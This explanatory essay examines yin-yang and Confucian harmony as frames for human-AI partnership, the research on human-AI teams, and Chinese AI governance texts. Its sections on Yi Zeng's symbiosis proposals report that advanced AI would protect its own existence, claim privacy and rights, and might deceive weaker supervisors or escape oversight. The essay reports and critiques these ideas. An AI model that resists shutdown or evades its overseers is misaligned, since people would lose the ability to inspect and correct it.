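# Yin-yang and harmony as ways of thinking about humans and AI

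## What yin-yang and harmony mean

Yin and yang are a pair of terms from early Chinese thought. They stand for two aspects of a thing or process that oppose, depend on, contain and turn into each other. Harmony (*he*) is a related idea: an order that comes from adjusting different elements to one another, as opposed to making them the same. Both ideas are more than two thousand years old, and both now appear in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where authors use them to make four claims:

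- Humans and AI are natural partners, because each supplies what the other lacks.
- Societies should keep the benefits and the risks of AI in balance.
- People and machines, or rival states, should live in harmony, an aim that the lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles traces to Confucian thought.
- Technology need not follow a single Western model, as the philosopher Yuk Hui argues under the name "cosmotechnics".

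These four claims are independent, so each needs its own evidence, even though their shared vocabulary makes them look like one outlook. A hospital might find that its doctors diagnose better with AI than without it, but that would not show whether China and the United States can agree on rules for the technology. Someone could also accept Hui's argument and still think that a partnership between people and machines is unrealistic.

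### Yin and yang

The words *yin* and *yang* began as descriptions of light. On oracle bones, the animal remains that Chinese diviners inscribed from about the 14th century BCE, they refer to weather and the movement of the sun, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Yinyang (Yin-yang)*. In the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics, *yang* occurs six times, five of them meaning the sunny southern side of a mountain, and *yin* means the shadier northern side, according to the same encyclopedia's *Gender in Chinese Philosophy*. A dictionary from about 100 CE defines *yin* as the north side of a mountain but the south bank of a river, so whether south is yin or yang depends on what it is south of.

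The philosopher Robin R. Wang (2013), in *Understanding of Yin Yang*, starts from the same hill. One side is bright and the other dark only because the sun is shining on a slope, and Wang asks whether yin and yang would exist at all if either the sun or the hill were absent. On this account, yin and yang describe how things relate to each other in a particular place at a particular time, rather than two substances or kinds of thing. Wang borrows an illustration from the sinologist Alfred Forke. The left hand is yang and the right hand yin, but both are yang when raised, both are yin when lowered, and both are yang when hot, whatever their position. It would therefore be absurd to argue about whether the right hand is really yin or yang.

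Wang then sorts the ways in which yin and yang can relate to each other into six, with examples mostly from early texts:

1. Opposition (*maodun*): light is opposed to dark, and a forceful manner to a yielding one.
2. Interdependence (*xiangyi*): a door has to both open and close, since one that never moved would be a wall and one that never closed would be a gap.
3. Mutual inclusion (*huhan*): summer is the most yang of the seasons, yet it already holds the yin that will grow through autumn and peak in winter.
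4. Interaction (*jiaogan*): a change on one side changes the other, so that in traditional medicine too much yin in the body is a sickness of yang.
5. Mutual support (*hubu*): a wheelwright uses fire to bring the soft, loosely grained wood of a hub up to the strength of the dense wood, and the wheel stays round even when it wears.
6. Transformation (*zhuanhua*): each side eventually becomes the other, or as the *He Guanzi*, a text of the Warring States period, puts it, "Things develop to their extremes and then reverse."

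Wang finds it ambiguous to say that two things "are like yin and yang", because several of these relations usually hold at once and the speaker may mean any of the six. Someone who calls humans and AI yin and yang is probably thinking of the wheel, in which two unlike materials do a job that neither could do alone. But opposition, or *maodun*, is just as much a part of yin and yang. The word literally means "shield-spear", after a story about a merchant who boasts that nothing can pierce his shields and that his spears can pierce anything. Mao Zedong used it in the title of his essay *On Contradiction*, where the unity of opposites drives class struggle, so the vocabulary has been used to promote revolution as well as peace and balance.

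The popular idea of yin and yang is much simpler. Wang's *Yinyang* (2012) quotes an online dictionary that defines them as "Two complementary principles of Chinese philosophy", one negative, dark and feminine, the other positive, bright and masculine, whose interaction maintains the harmony of the universe. It also quotes parenting advice in which masculine energy pushes children away and feminine energy draws them close. People usually conclude that the two should be balanced, and they apply this to business, sports and industrial ecology. When people treat yin and yang as fixed qualities, they can use the words to label almost any contrast, as the essayist Joe Carlsmith does when he uses yin for receptivity and yang for control.

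Neither dictionary definition mentions the sixth relation, in which one side turns into the other. Without it, balance looks like a fixed arrangement between two permanent sides. In the older view, no balance is permanent. Wang illustrates this with the sun, the best example of yang. When the sun's power reaches its extreme, it needs yin to anchor and renew it, so it sets. Someone who thinks this way looks for the opposite force that is already at work but not yet visible, and sometimes acts on one side to change the other.

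Wang thinks the common accounts also overlook generation (*sheng*, a word that first referred to a plant coming out of the soil). Yin and yang matter because their interaction produces a third thing, and Wang even calls yin-yang thinking triadic. By this standard, a claim of partnership holds only if the two parties differ, need each other, and together produce something neither had before.

### Harmony and sameness

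Yin-yang concerns a pair, while harmony can include any number of elements. The classical texts explain harmony through cooking and music. The best-known passage is in the *Zuozhuan*, an early narrative history, and Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013) gives part of it in English. A duke says that Ju is the only one of his courtiers in harmony with him. His minister Yan Zi objects that Ju is merely the *same* as the duke. When the duke asks whether harmony and sameness are different, Yan Zi answers with a recipe.

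Yan Zi says harmony is like a stew. The cook combines fish and meat with water, salt, vinegar and plum over a fire, making up for whatever is lacking and cutting back whatever is too strong. Ruler and minister should work in the same way. When the ruler approves of a flawed plan, the minister points out the flaw, and the plan gets better. Ju, however, approves of whatever the duke approves of. Yan Zi compares this to seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat. By that standard, a chatbot that endorses all its user's ideas is acting like Ju and is not in harmony with the user.

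Yan Zi makes the same point about music, where high and low notes, fast and slow passages, and sorrowful and joyful sounds complete one another. The philosopher Chenyang Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, translates both halves of the speech and traces the idea further back, to a scholar-minister called Shi Bo. Shi Bo's speech is in the *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches from the early Chinese states. The sinologist Christian Soffel places him between 781 and 770 BCE, in conversation with an official at the court of the Zhou king. China Youth Daily's *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025) translates his central line as "Uniformity does not lead to continuation; it is harmony that begets new things." Shi Bo said that kings should marry outside their own clan, draw wealth from many places and choose ministers who will argue with them. The newspaper takes his line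 to mean that those in power should preserve the particular features of different people and things, so a Chinese state-affiliated outlet still explains harmony partly by contrasting it with uniformity.

The shortest statement of the idea is a saying of Confucius in *Analects* 13.23. In Li's translation, the morally refined person (*junzi*) "harmonizes but does not seek sameness", and the petty person does the reverse.

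Li draws a general account of harmony from these passages. Harmony depends on tension between different elements rather than perfect agreement, and it takes continual effort. It constrains every party while leaving each one room to flourish. Monopoly and hegemony are contrary to it. Not every accommodation counts as harmony, and Li cites the Confucian thinker Xunzi, who regarded harmonizing with others through wickedness as fawning. This matters for the AI debate because the English word "harmony" easily suggests the absence of conflict, while in these texts an arrangement without open disagreement may be the opposite of harmony.

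*Tension and harmony* (Chiu, 2017), a comment on Li's later book on harmony, points to tensions between the ideal of harmony and other Confucian claims about humanity and the world. *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) asks whether the ideal can work in societies where people hold different views of the good life. It concludes that harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, though a conflict between them is always possible. The soup analogy suggests why, since a soup has a cook who is not one of the ingredients and who decides what is too salty. In Yan Zi's version, the minister may correct the duke, and even ought to, but the duke keeps his authority.

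### Ranking yang above yin

Harmony, then, can coexist with hierarchy, and so can yin and yang. The clearest case is the *Chunqiu fanlu* (*Luxuriant Gems of the Spring and Autumn*), traditionally credited to Dong Zhongshu, a court scholar of the second century BCE who brought yin-yang theory into Confucianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy in Han Dynasty China*, the work links yang with virtue, humanity and life, and yin with vice, violence and death, and includes the instruction to "honor yang and denigrate yin". One chapter, *Heaven's Way Is Not Dualistic*, even claims that Heaven regards everything in the yin position as bad.

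The same work nonetheless holds that neither yin nor yang produces anything alone. Its author saw no conflict between needing yin and ranking it below yang. He also applied the scheme to society, where the sovereign is yang and the minister yin, and the father is yang and the son yin. Under this scheme, sons take orders from fathers and wives from husbands.

Scholars disagree about how typical this ranking was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unusual and finds that most early texts give yin and yang balanced weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gender says that Chinese thinkers generally presented the pair as hierarchical. It cites a commentary in the *Book of Changes*, the old divination manual, where heaven and yang are honorable and earth and yin are lowly. It also notes that Daoist texts, above all the *Laozi*, reversed the order and prized yin's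 yielding qualities. Yet the same encyclopedia's entry on yin-yang denies that any of the main conceptions ranked the two by value. That denial is too strong, because the *Chunqiu fanlu* plainly does rank them. It is harder to settle whether Dong broke with the tradition or sharpened something already in it.

It hardly matters which for the use of these ideas today, because either way two sides can complete each other while one gives the orders. Wang, quoted in the gender entry, sees yin-yang as a valuable resource for thinking about equality between men and women, but adds that people often used it to justify treating women inhumanely. A writer who calls humans and AI yin and yang therefore hasn't yet said whether they are equals or, if not, which is in charge.

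### Three questions for any use of these ideas

Yin and yang are two aspects of something, in some stated respect. The benefits and risks of AI fit this fairly well, since both belong to one technology and often to one capability. Humans and AI fit less easily because they are separate things, so the comparison is only definite when applied to an activity that involves both, such as reading a scan or writing a program. "Harmony between states" also needs to be made specific, because the parties might be governments, companies or populations, and what suits one may not suit another.

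Balance rarely means equal amounts. A fish stew, for example, needs much less salt than fish. In the classical examples, people can check the result, such as whether the stew tastes right or the wheel stays round. The *Zuozhuan* warns that too much yin brings diseases of cold and too much yang diseases of heat. Even Dong's rainmaking had a result to check. He took a spring drought to mean an excess of yang, so his remedy was to shut the city's south gate, keep the men indoors and have the women appear in public. This would not have brought rain, but everyone could see what the imbalance was, what was supposed to correct it and whether it had worked. A call to balance the benefits and risks of AI should be at least as specific.

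In traditional yin-yang thinking, a side that keeps growing reaches its extreme and then reverses, as summer gives way to autumn. Popular use leaves this idea out, and it is also the least safe part to apply to AI. Seasons change because the Earth orbits the sun, regardless of what people do, but AI has no known cycle of that kind. Its abilities might level off, laws might hold them back, or they might keep increasing while people come to depend on them more. Anyone who expects a balance between humans and AI to last needs to explain what would slow or reverse the growth of the stronger side, and why they think it would act in time.

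## Humans and AI as complementary partners

Anyone who claims that humans and AI are natural partners has to name something people contribute that AI lacks. The philosopher Robin R. Wang looks for it in Daoism. In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021), Wang set out to bring Daoist philosophy into the discussion of the challenges technology poses. Wang's later essay *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026) starts from a line in the *Daodejing* (also called the *Laozi*): "The bright Dao appears dim."

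Wang argues that developers design AI systems to reduce uncertainty and ambiguity, so a brighter system, meaning one that leaves less unclear, counts as better. People can also hesitate, stay silent or leave a meaning open. Wang calls this "dim knowing" and describes it as a choice to hold back clarity rather than as ignorance. For example, a doctor who already suspects a diagnosis might wait to share it until the patient is ready.

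Wang says that machines cannot choose to dim themselves. But a chatbot can decline to answer, admit doubt or ask a question first, so the outward behavior isn't unique to humans. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a machine's restraint is never voluntary, which the essay takes for granted.

Wang describes the machine as bright and the human as dim, which would make AI yang and humans yin. *A Yin-Yang Framework for Cross-Cultural Knowledge Management* (Yi, Fu and Duan, 2025) instead treats AI as yin because it is structured, consistent and passive, and humans as yang because they are flexible and bring ethical judgment and knowledge of local culture. In a multinational company, AI would process the data, employees would interpret the results in light of local norms, and their feedback would improve the system. Both assignments could be right, since a thing is yin or yang only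 in some respect. But "passive" is a poor description of AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and the framework is conceptual, with no data to test it.

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply yin-yang to human-AI work by name. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (2026) includes it among several Daoist ideas for designing technology that helps people reflect. Xie's *Alternative AI Philosophy* (2026) proposes a Daoist approach to AI in education, but builds it on other concepts, such as self-cultivation. Most of the evidence about partnership comes from research that doesn't mention yin-yang.

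### Opposites in management

Management researchers have used yin-yang for longer. In *Global Implications of the Indigenous Epistemological System from the East*, Peter Ping Li (2016) contrasts "yin-yang balancing" with Aristotle's logic, which he calls "either/or" because it separates opposites completely. Li's "either/and" logic treats opposites as partly conflicting and partly complementary, so a manager should separate them in some ways and integrate them in others. For instance, two companies might cooperate on a technical standard while competing for customers. Li wasn't writing about AI, but his idea is easy to apply to it. A radiologist and an AI can be partners in reading a scan and also rivals for the job.

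Li has called yin-yang "superior to all" other ways of handling paradox, but *Is Yin-Yang superior for paradox research?* disputes this. *Applying a Yin–Yang Perspective to the Theory of Paradox* (2021), a review of Chinese management research, finds that scholars propose yin-yang as a way to supplement and improve Western management. This more modest claim is enough for thinking about humans and AI, because recognizing that a partner can also be a rival doesn't require a superior logic.

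The same mixture appears in the choice between automation, where a machine takes over a task, and augmentation, where a person and a machine do it together. The two are hard to separate, although business books often advise companies to prefer augmentation. If radiologists correct an AI's readings, for example, their corrections can become training data. The AI may then read simple scans alone, while the radiologists work with it on difficult ones. Augmentation has then led to automation and on to a new kind of augmentation, much as yin and yang turn into each other. A successful partnership can therefore be a step towards replacing the human partner.

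### Yi Zeng's human-AI symbiosis

Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, has made the most detailed case for partnership. Zeng's goal is a "symbiotic society" of humans and AI. The biological metaphor also has a Western history. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wrote in 1960 of a "man-computer symbiosis" between two dissimilar organisms. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems together, while Zeng also asks what they would owe each other.

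*Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) lists three ways to see AI: as a tool, as a partner, or as a competitor or enemy. The same slides describe a system that was far from a partner, the planning software in Chinese food-delivery apps. It held every rider to the pace of the fastest, and slower riders lost money. Zeng pointed out that the software did not understand what speeding up meant for the riders, who could die in traffic. Zeng wrote that existing machines processed information but did not understand.

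Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, wrote rules for a later stage, when AI may match or exceed human intelligence and, in their view, be alive. The rules put duties on both sides:

- AI should match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism, avoid harming people and comply with the law. It should protect its own existence, but not by endangering others or against a legal decision.
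- Humans should respect AI's privacy as long as this doesn't endanger human safety. They should not threaten the survival of advanced AI as a group for their own benefit, unless it poses an extreme existential risk to humanity.
- Both should build mutual trust through communication and a suitable degree of transparency, and both should take part in making the laws.

Much depends on the exceptions, but the principles don't specify who decides when an exception applies. Privacy is the hardest case, because people may have to inspect an AI's inner workings to find out whether it is dangerous. The principles require AI to explain itself where its privacy affects humans, but an explanation from the suspected system is weak evidence.

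*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a research plan. It proposes co-alignment, in which humans and advanced AI shape shared values together, instead of people fitting AI only to human values. The proposal responds to the limits of supervision. People could not reliably judge the work of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. A weaker AI could supervise it, but might miss its deceptions, and the stronger AI might have no reason to keep learning from the weaker one.

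The plan therefore combines two methods. The first is external oversight, with automated tests to identify where and why an AI's values diverge from people's, within fixed red lines and with a "human-centered ultimate decision". The second is built-in empathy. The AI would first acquire a sense of self, so that it could recognize the effects of its actions. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and finally to care about their interests as its own. The model for this is the morality of mammals, which, according to the paper, grew out of care for offspring.

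Each method is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. An AI that is good at inferring what people think could use that skill to deceive them, so it needs oversight. An AI that merely obeys rules may fail in situations the rules don't cover, so it needs empathy. Zeng and colleagues want to begin while people can still control AI, and they compare the process to teaching a child. The comparison is optimistic, since children are born with the social instincts that this plan has to create. The researchers concede that there would be "no guarantee" that a superintelligence would live in harmony with humans.

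### Shared values and the last word

People can, in a weak sense, let AI help shape values and still make the final decisions themselves, if AI advises them as Yan Zi's minister advises the duke. For example, AI might point out that people treat animals inconsistently, and people might then change their views.

In a stronger sense, AI's values would count even when people reject them. Suppose a superintelligence asks for a right to privacy and people refuse. Either the refusal stands and human values decide the matter, or it doesn't and humans no longer have the final say. Zeng and colleagues don't make clear which sense they mean. They expect a superintelligence to ask for rights and see no reason it should keep to conventional human values, but they also want it to stay human-centered.

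Even the weak sense has a problem, because if AI helps to form human values, people may make the final decisions but approve whatever AI has persuaded them to want. And if a superintelligence can escape supervision, as the paper warns, humans will keep their authority only as long as the AI remains empathetic.

Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, puts more weight on control. In a July 2026 interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English, Xue said that humans are not AI's masters and that AI should never become humanity's master. The interviewer objected that a partnership would mean recognizing AI as an agent in its own right, even though people might still need to control it. Xue agreed that this was likely to be contentious, but said that humanity "must retain ultimate control". Xue also ruled out delegating value judgments to AI, a position that allows AI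 to give advice but excludes the strong form of co-alignment.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also supports partnership, provided that people keep leadership and ultimate authority. This position is coherent and has many precedents in the classical texts, but it describes a partnership between a superior and a subordinate.

### When a team beats its better member

Whoever is in charge, the claim of partnership makes a prediction that researchers can test. They speak of complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing errors (L, for "loss") on the same set of cases:

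L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

The team's error must be lower than that of either the human or the AI working alone.

Suppose a human answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs, and how those frequencies change if the AI improves to 99%.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
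|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 79.2% |
| Only the AI right | 18% | 19.8% |
| Only the human right | 8% | 0.8% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 0.2% |
| Team with a perfect chooser | 98% | 99.8% |
| Team that tosses a coin when they disagree | 85% | 89.5% |

If a team always knows whether to believe the human or the AI, it fails only when both are wrong. With the weaker AI, such a team reaches 98%, 8 points better than the AI alone. A team that tosses a coin whenever the two disagree gets 85%, the average of its members' scores, and would do better to let the AI answer everything. Different strengths therefore aren't enough unless someone also knows which member to trust.

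With the better AI, the human can add at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The second team must also pick the right answer in 96% of disagreements to match its AI, compared with 69% for the first team. The human can still help, since a team that always chose correctly would remove four-fifths of the AI's errors. Small gains can also matter at scale, as Carnegie Mellon University points out in discussing a study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms. On that many cases, 0.8 points would mean up to about 9,600 more correct answers.

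### What experiments have found

Weiss (2026) states in *Human-AI Collaboration* that the evidence shows that humans and AI perform better together than alone. This is true on average if "alone" means humans without AI, but not if it also includes AI without humans.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

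The average hides a sharp divide. When humans were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

- In classifying images of birds, humans were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.
- In spotting fake hotel reviews, humans were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

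In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, a human made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it often overrule the AI when it is right. If so, giving the human the final decision works worst on tasks where the AI is better than the human.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Its October 26, 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on a small share of the results, and the researchers checked only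 small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, both figures fit the pattern in the earlier analysis, which shares almost no studies with this one.

Both analyses also give some support to partnership. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better at creating content than at choosing among fixed options, although on creative tasks their advantage over the better member alone (g = 0.19) was not clearly different from zero. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. This was a correlation, so the tasks that people can divide may be the ones that suit teams. The result still fits Wang's example of the wheel, in which each kind of wood has its own job.

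In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced complementarity, which they say can arise when partners have different information or process the same information differently. In the first of two experiments, an AI estimated house prices from tables, while the human participants could also see a photograph of each house. In the second, people classified images with AI models whose abilities differed from theirs by varying amounts. Teams in both experiments beat humans alone and AI alone. The advantage in the first experiment would disappear if the AI also had the photographs, so a lasting partnership needs a difference that engineers can't easily remove.

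### A limit on combining answers

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, June 2026) presents an impossibility result. Its benchmark is stricter than the usual one because it compares the team on each case with whichever member did better on that case. Even the perfect chooser in the table would only tie with this benchmark, since it can only pick one of the members' answers.

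For yes-or-no classification, Ferrario proves that no team can pass this test if its answer always lies between its members' answers. Suppose a human puts the chance of a tumor at 60%, an AI puts it at 90%, and the team settles on 75%. The AI's answer is better than the team's if there is a tumor, and the human's is better if there isn't. The proof also assumes that assigning more probability to the truth never increases the measured error, which is true of the common error measures.

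The result doesn't cover numerical estimates. If a house is worth $400,000 and the two partners guess $350,000 and $430,000, their average of $390,000 is closer than either guess. The result may also not apply to classification if the team can give a probability higher or lower than both partners' answers. If a human and an AI start from even odds and each reach 80% confidence in the same answer from separate evidence, the combined evidence supports about 94%.

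Ordinary complementarity is still possible under the theorem, as the bird experiment shows. The theorem is most relevant to Wang's point about producing a third thing. A team that only picks the better of two answers can be very useful without producing anything new.

### Responsibility and purpose

Defenders of partnership can reply that they mean more than accuracy. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) observes that AI lacks intrinsic values and cannot bear responsibility, so people have to supply both. Ferrario and colleagues add that an accurate team may treat some groups unfairly, weaken accountability or take more effort than its gains justify. A complementary team may also perform badly, since two poor judges can be complementary if they do slightly better together than either does alone.

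This reply is sound, but it means that partnership can reduce accuracy. Keeping a human in charge of the hotel reviews lowered it by four points. That loss might be acceptable in a courtroom, where a defendant needs someone to appeal to, but not in a spam filter. Responsibility also doesn't require a human in every decision. A hospital director answers for thousands of procedures without performing them, and could answer for an AI's work in the same way. A doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends, on the other hand, is only agreeing with it, as the courtier Ju agreed with the duke.

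People also value some work for its own sake. Someone may want to write a song or raise a child even if a machine could do it better. Working with AI may also change what people can do later, which Vaccaro and colleagues note their estimates don't capture. Xue Lan worries about "cognitive offloading", or handing one's thinking over to technology, but expects curiosity and creativity to survive if people keep exercising them. A partnership that gives better answers now could still leave the human partner with less to contribute later.

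## Harmony and balance in Chinese statements on AI

Chinese officials often use the language of harmony when they write about AI, but few describe AI as a partner in Zeng's sense. Sometimes the harmony is between states or organizations. When it is between people and machines, the machines stay under human control.

### Two sets of principles from 2019

Two Chinese sets of AI principles are easy to confuse because both mention harmony and they appeared 23 days apart. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the earlier one, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (usually shortened to the Beijing AI Principles), on May 25, 2019, with endorsements from Peking University, Tsinghua University and several research institutes. One of its 15 principles, "Harmony and Cooperation", calls for people to cooperate across disciplines, organizations and regions, partly to avoid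 a "malicious AI race", rather than for cooperation between people and AI. Under another principle, AI should serve humanity and conform to human values.

The scope of the harmony principle is less clear because it also mentions "the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". Danit Gal, in an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, reports that Zeng explained the phrase as a Chinese idea of all life forms evolving in harmony rather than competition. Gal considers this idea especially relevant to humans and machines. Zeng's 2020 slides list harmony within families and governments, between countries, and between humans and AI. Zeng, the lead drafter, therefore had human-AI harmony in mind, but the published principle calls only for people to cooperate with one another.

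The second document is a set of eight national principles that a government expert committee issued on June 17, 2019. They appear in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) and in an official version, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Harmony comes first in this list, and here it does include machines, since AI development should "promote human-machine harmony". Cooperation between countries comes under a separate principle that doesn't mention harmony. The official English heading, "Harmony and Human-friendly", suggests the committee meant that AI should be good for people. The principles list nothing that people should do for AI in return.

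### Harmony with a tool

The same committee issued its Ethical Norms on September 25, 2021. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates their phrase on harmony as "human-computer harmony and friendliness", and AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) translates it as "human-machine harmony". Under the norms, people may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or shut a system down at any time, and humans bear the final responsibility.

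Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, links this phrase to Confucius's saying about harmony without sameness. The vocabulary fits, but none of the norms' 25 articles requires AI to disagree with its users, as Yan Zi's minister had to disagree with the duke, so a pleasant and obedient machine would count as harmonious under them. The paper's title comes from another saying in the *Analects*, and Di Toro infers that both humans and machines would need to learn from the morally noble person, so AI would need some kind of moral instruction.

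President Xi Jinping, by contrast, said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. Harmony comes up in the passage on relations between states. The Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), introduces that passage with *he zhong gong ji*, roughly "to cross a river together with hearts in accord". Zeng's slides cite the same phrase, from the *Book of Documents*, as a root of harmony and optimizing symbiosis. The official English version translates the phrase as "solidarity", so English readers cannot see the connection.

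Xi used the phrase to call for a larger role for the United Nations, common rules and technical standards, and help for poorer countries. He added that "a single string cannot make music", an image close to Yan Zi's comparison of harmony to different notes. He also asked how people should "get along" with thinking machines. Two days later, an editorial in the business outlet Yicai (2026) asked how humans and machines could live together in harmony, but that wording was the editorial's, not Xi's.

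| Text | Date | Parties to the harmony | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | May 25, 2019 | Disciplines, organizations, regions | Serves humanity and conforms to human values |
| National Governance Principles | June 17, 2019 | Humans and machines | Safe and controllable |
| Ethical Norms | September 25, 2021 | Humans and machines | Always under human control |
| Xi's speech | July 17, 2026 | States | "A trusted tool" under human control |

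Anyone who cites Xi's speech as evidence that China seeks harmony with AI has therefore misread who the harmony is between. Zeng's later proposals go well beyond all four texts by treating AI as having interests and giving it a share in making the rules.

### Development and security

The idea of balance also goes back to 2019. The Beijing AI Principles recommend, under "Adaptation and Moderation", that governance match the state of the technology, so that rules keep AI beneficial without hindering its proper use. The official English version of the national principles uses the phrase "better balance between development and governance". The usual formula is now "development and security", which means both pursuing AI's benefits and guarding against its risks. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety.

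Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, defends this approach as "two hands, both strong", arguing that risks may get out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that poor governance may stifle innovation. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed about China's latest AI safety framework in 华侨网's *新闻1+1* (2026), argues that unsafe innovation can do so much damage that it isn't really effective innovation. He recommends a "dynamic balance", with stricter safety requirements where the risk is higher. This is more useful to regulators than a general call for balance because it specifies where requirements should be stricter, though not by how much.

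The formula is less useful when development and security conflict. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the document Wen was discussing, comes from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both quote the same sentence from it, which commits the country to equal emphasis on development and security, makes innovation the "first priority", and makes preventing risks the starting point and the end point.

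A day after the framework came out, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and called for prompt safeguards against loss of control. In Xinhua's account, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

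In practice, development has tended to come first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice". But they thought the previous version of the framework, with its detailed countermeasures, might be starting to give safety real weight. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), China's plan for 2026 to 2030 covers safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response in more detail than the previous plan did. But its only concrete examples of risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, while its goals for AI development include "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence.

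### Three meanings of balance

A call to balance AI's benefits and risks can mean at least three things:

- **Weighing:** go ahead if the expected benefits are greater than the expected harms.
- **Keeping pace:** make AI safer as fast as it becomes more capable.
- **Limits:** refuse certain risks, however large the benefits.

Suppose an AI system brings 10 units of benefit a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units a year, twice the benefit, so someone who weighs the two would stop using the system. Someone who gives them "equal emphasis" could take both seriously and still not know what to do.

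The table varies the numbers and adds a limit that forbids any yearly chance of disaster above 0.1%.

| Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected yearly loss | Decision by weighing | Decision under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 20 | Stop | Stop |
| 30 | 1% | 20 | Go ahead | Stop |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10 | Go ahead | Stop |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2 | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Between the first row and the third, engineers doubled the benefit and halved the danger. That might count as keeping pace, and weighing the benefit against the danger now favors the system. But a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about a 39% chance over a century, which a society might refuse however large the benefit.

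Weighing depends heavily on the estimated probability. In the first row, the decision changes if the true chance is below 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely. A limit depends less on exact figures for benefits, but someone still has to choose the threshold and determine whether a system exceeds it. If the threshold is too strict, people lose benefits that were worth the risk.

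### The 45-degree line

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed the idea of keeping pace in the most detail. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both improve at the same rate, so development follows a 45-degree line, though they allow some deviation. Their "law" is a recommendation, and they argue that AI has so far fallen well below the line.

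Their technical framework draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" rather than on classical Chinese thought. Still, the rule resembles the popular idea of yin and yang, especially as restated in *Physical AI* (2026), which says that capability and safety may fluctuate in the short term but neither should persistently outpace the other.

Improving capability and safety at the same rate doesn't close an existing gap between them. If a system scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, adding 10 points to each still leaves safety 40 points behind. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, report that leading models scored much higher on capability than on safety, so safety would have to improve faster for a while. The angle of the line also depends on how a researcher scales each axis, because capability and safety have no common unit.

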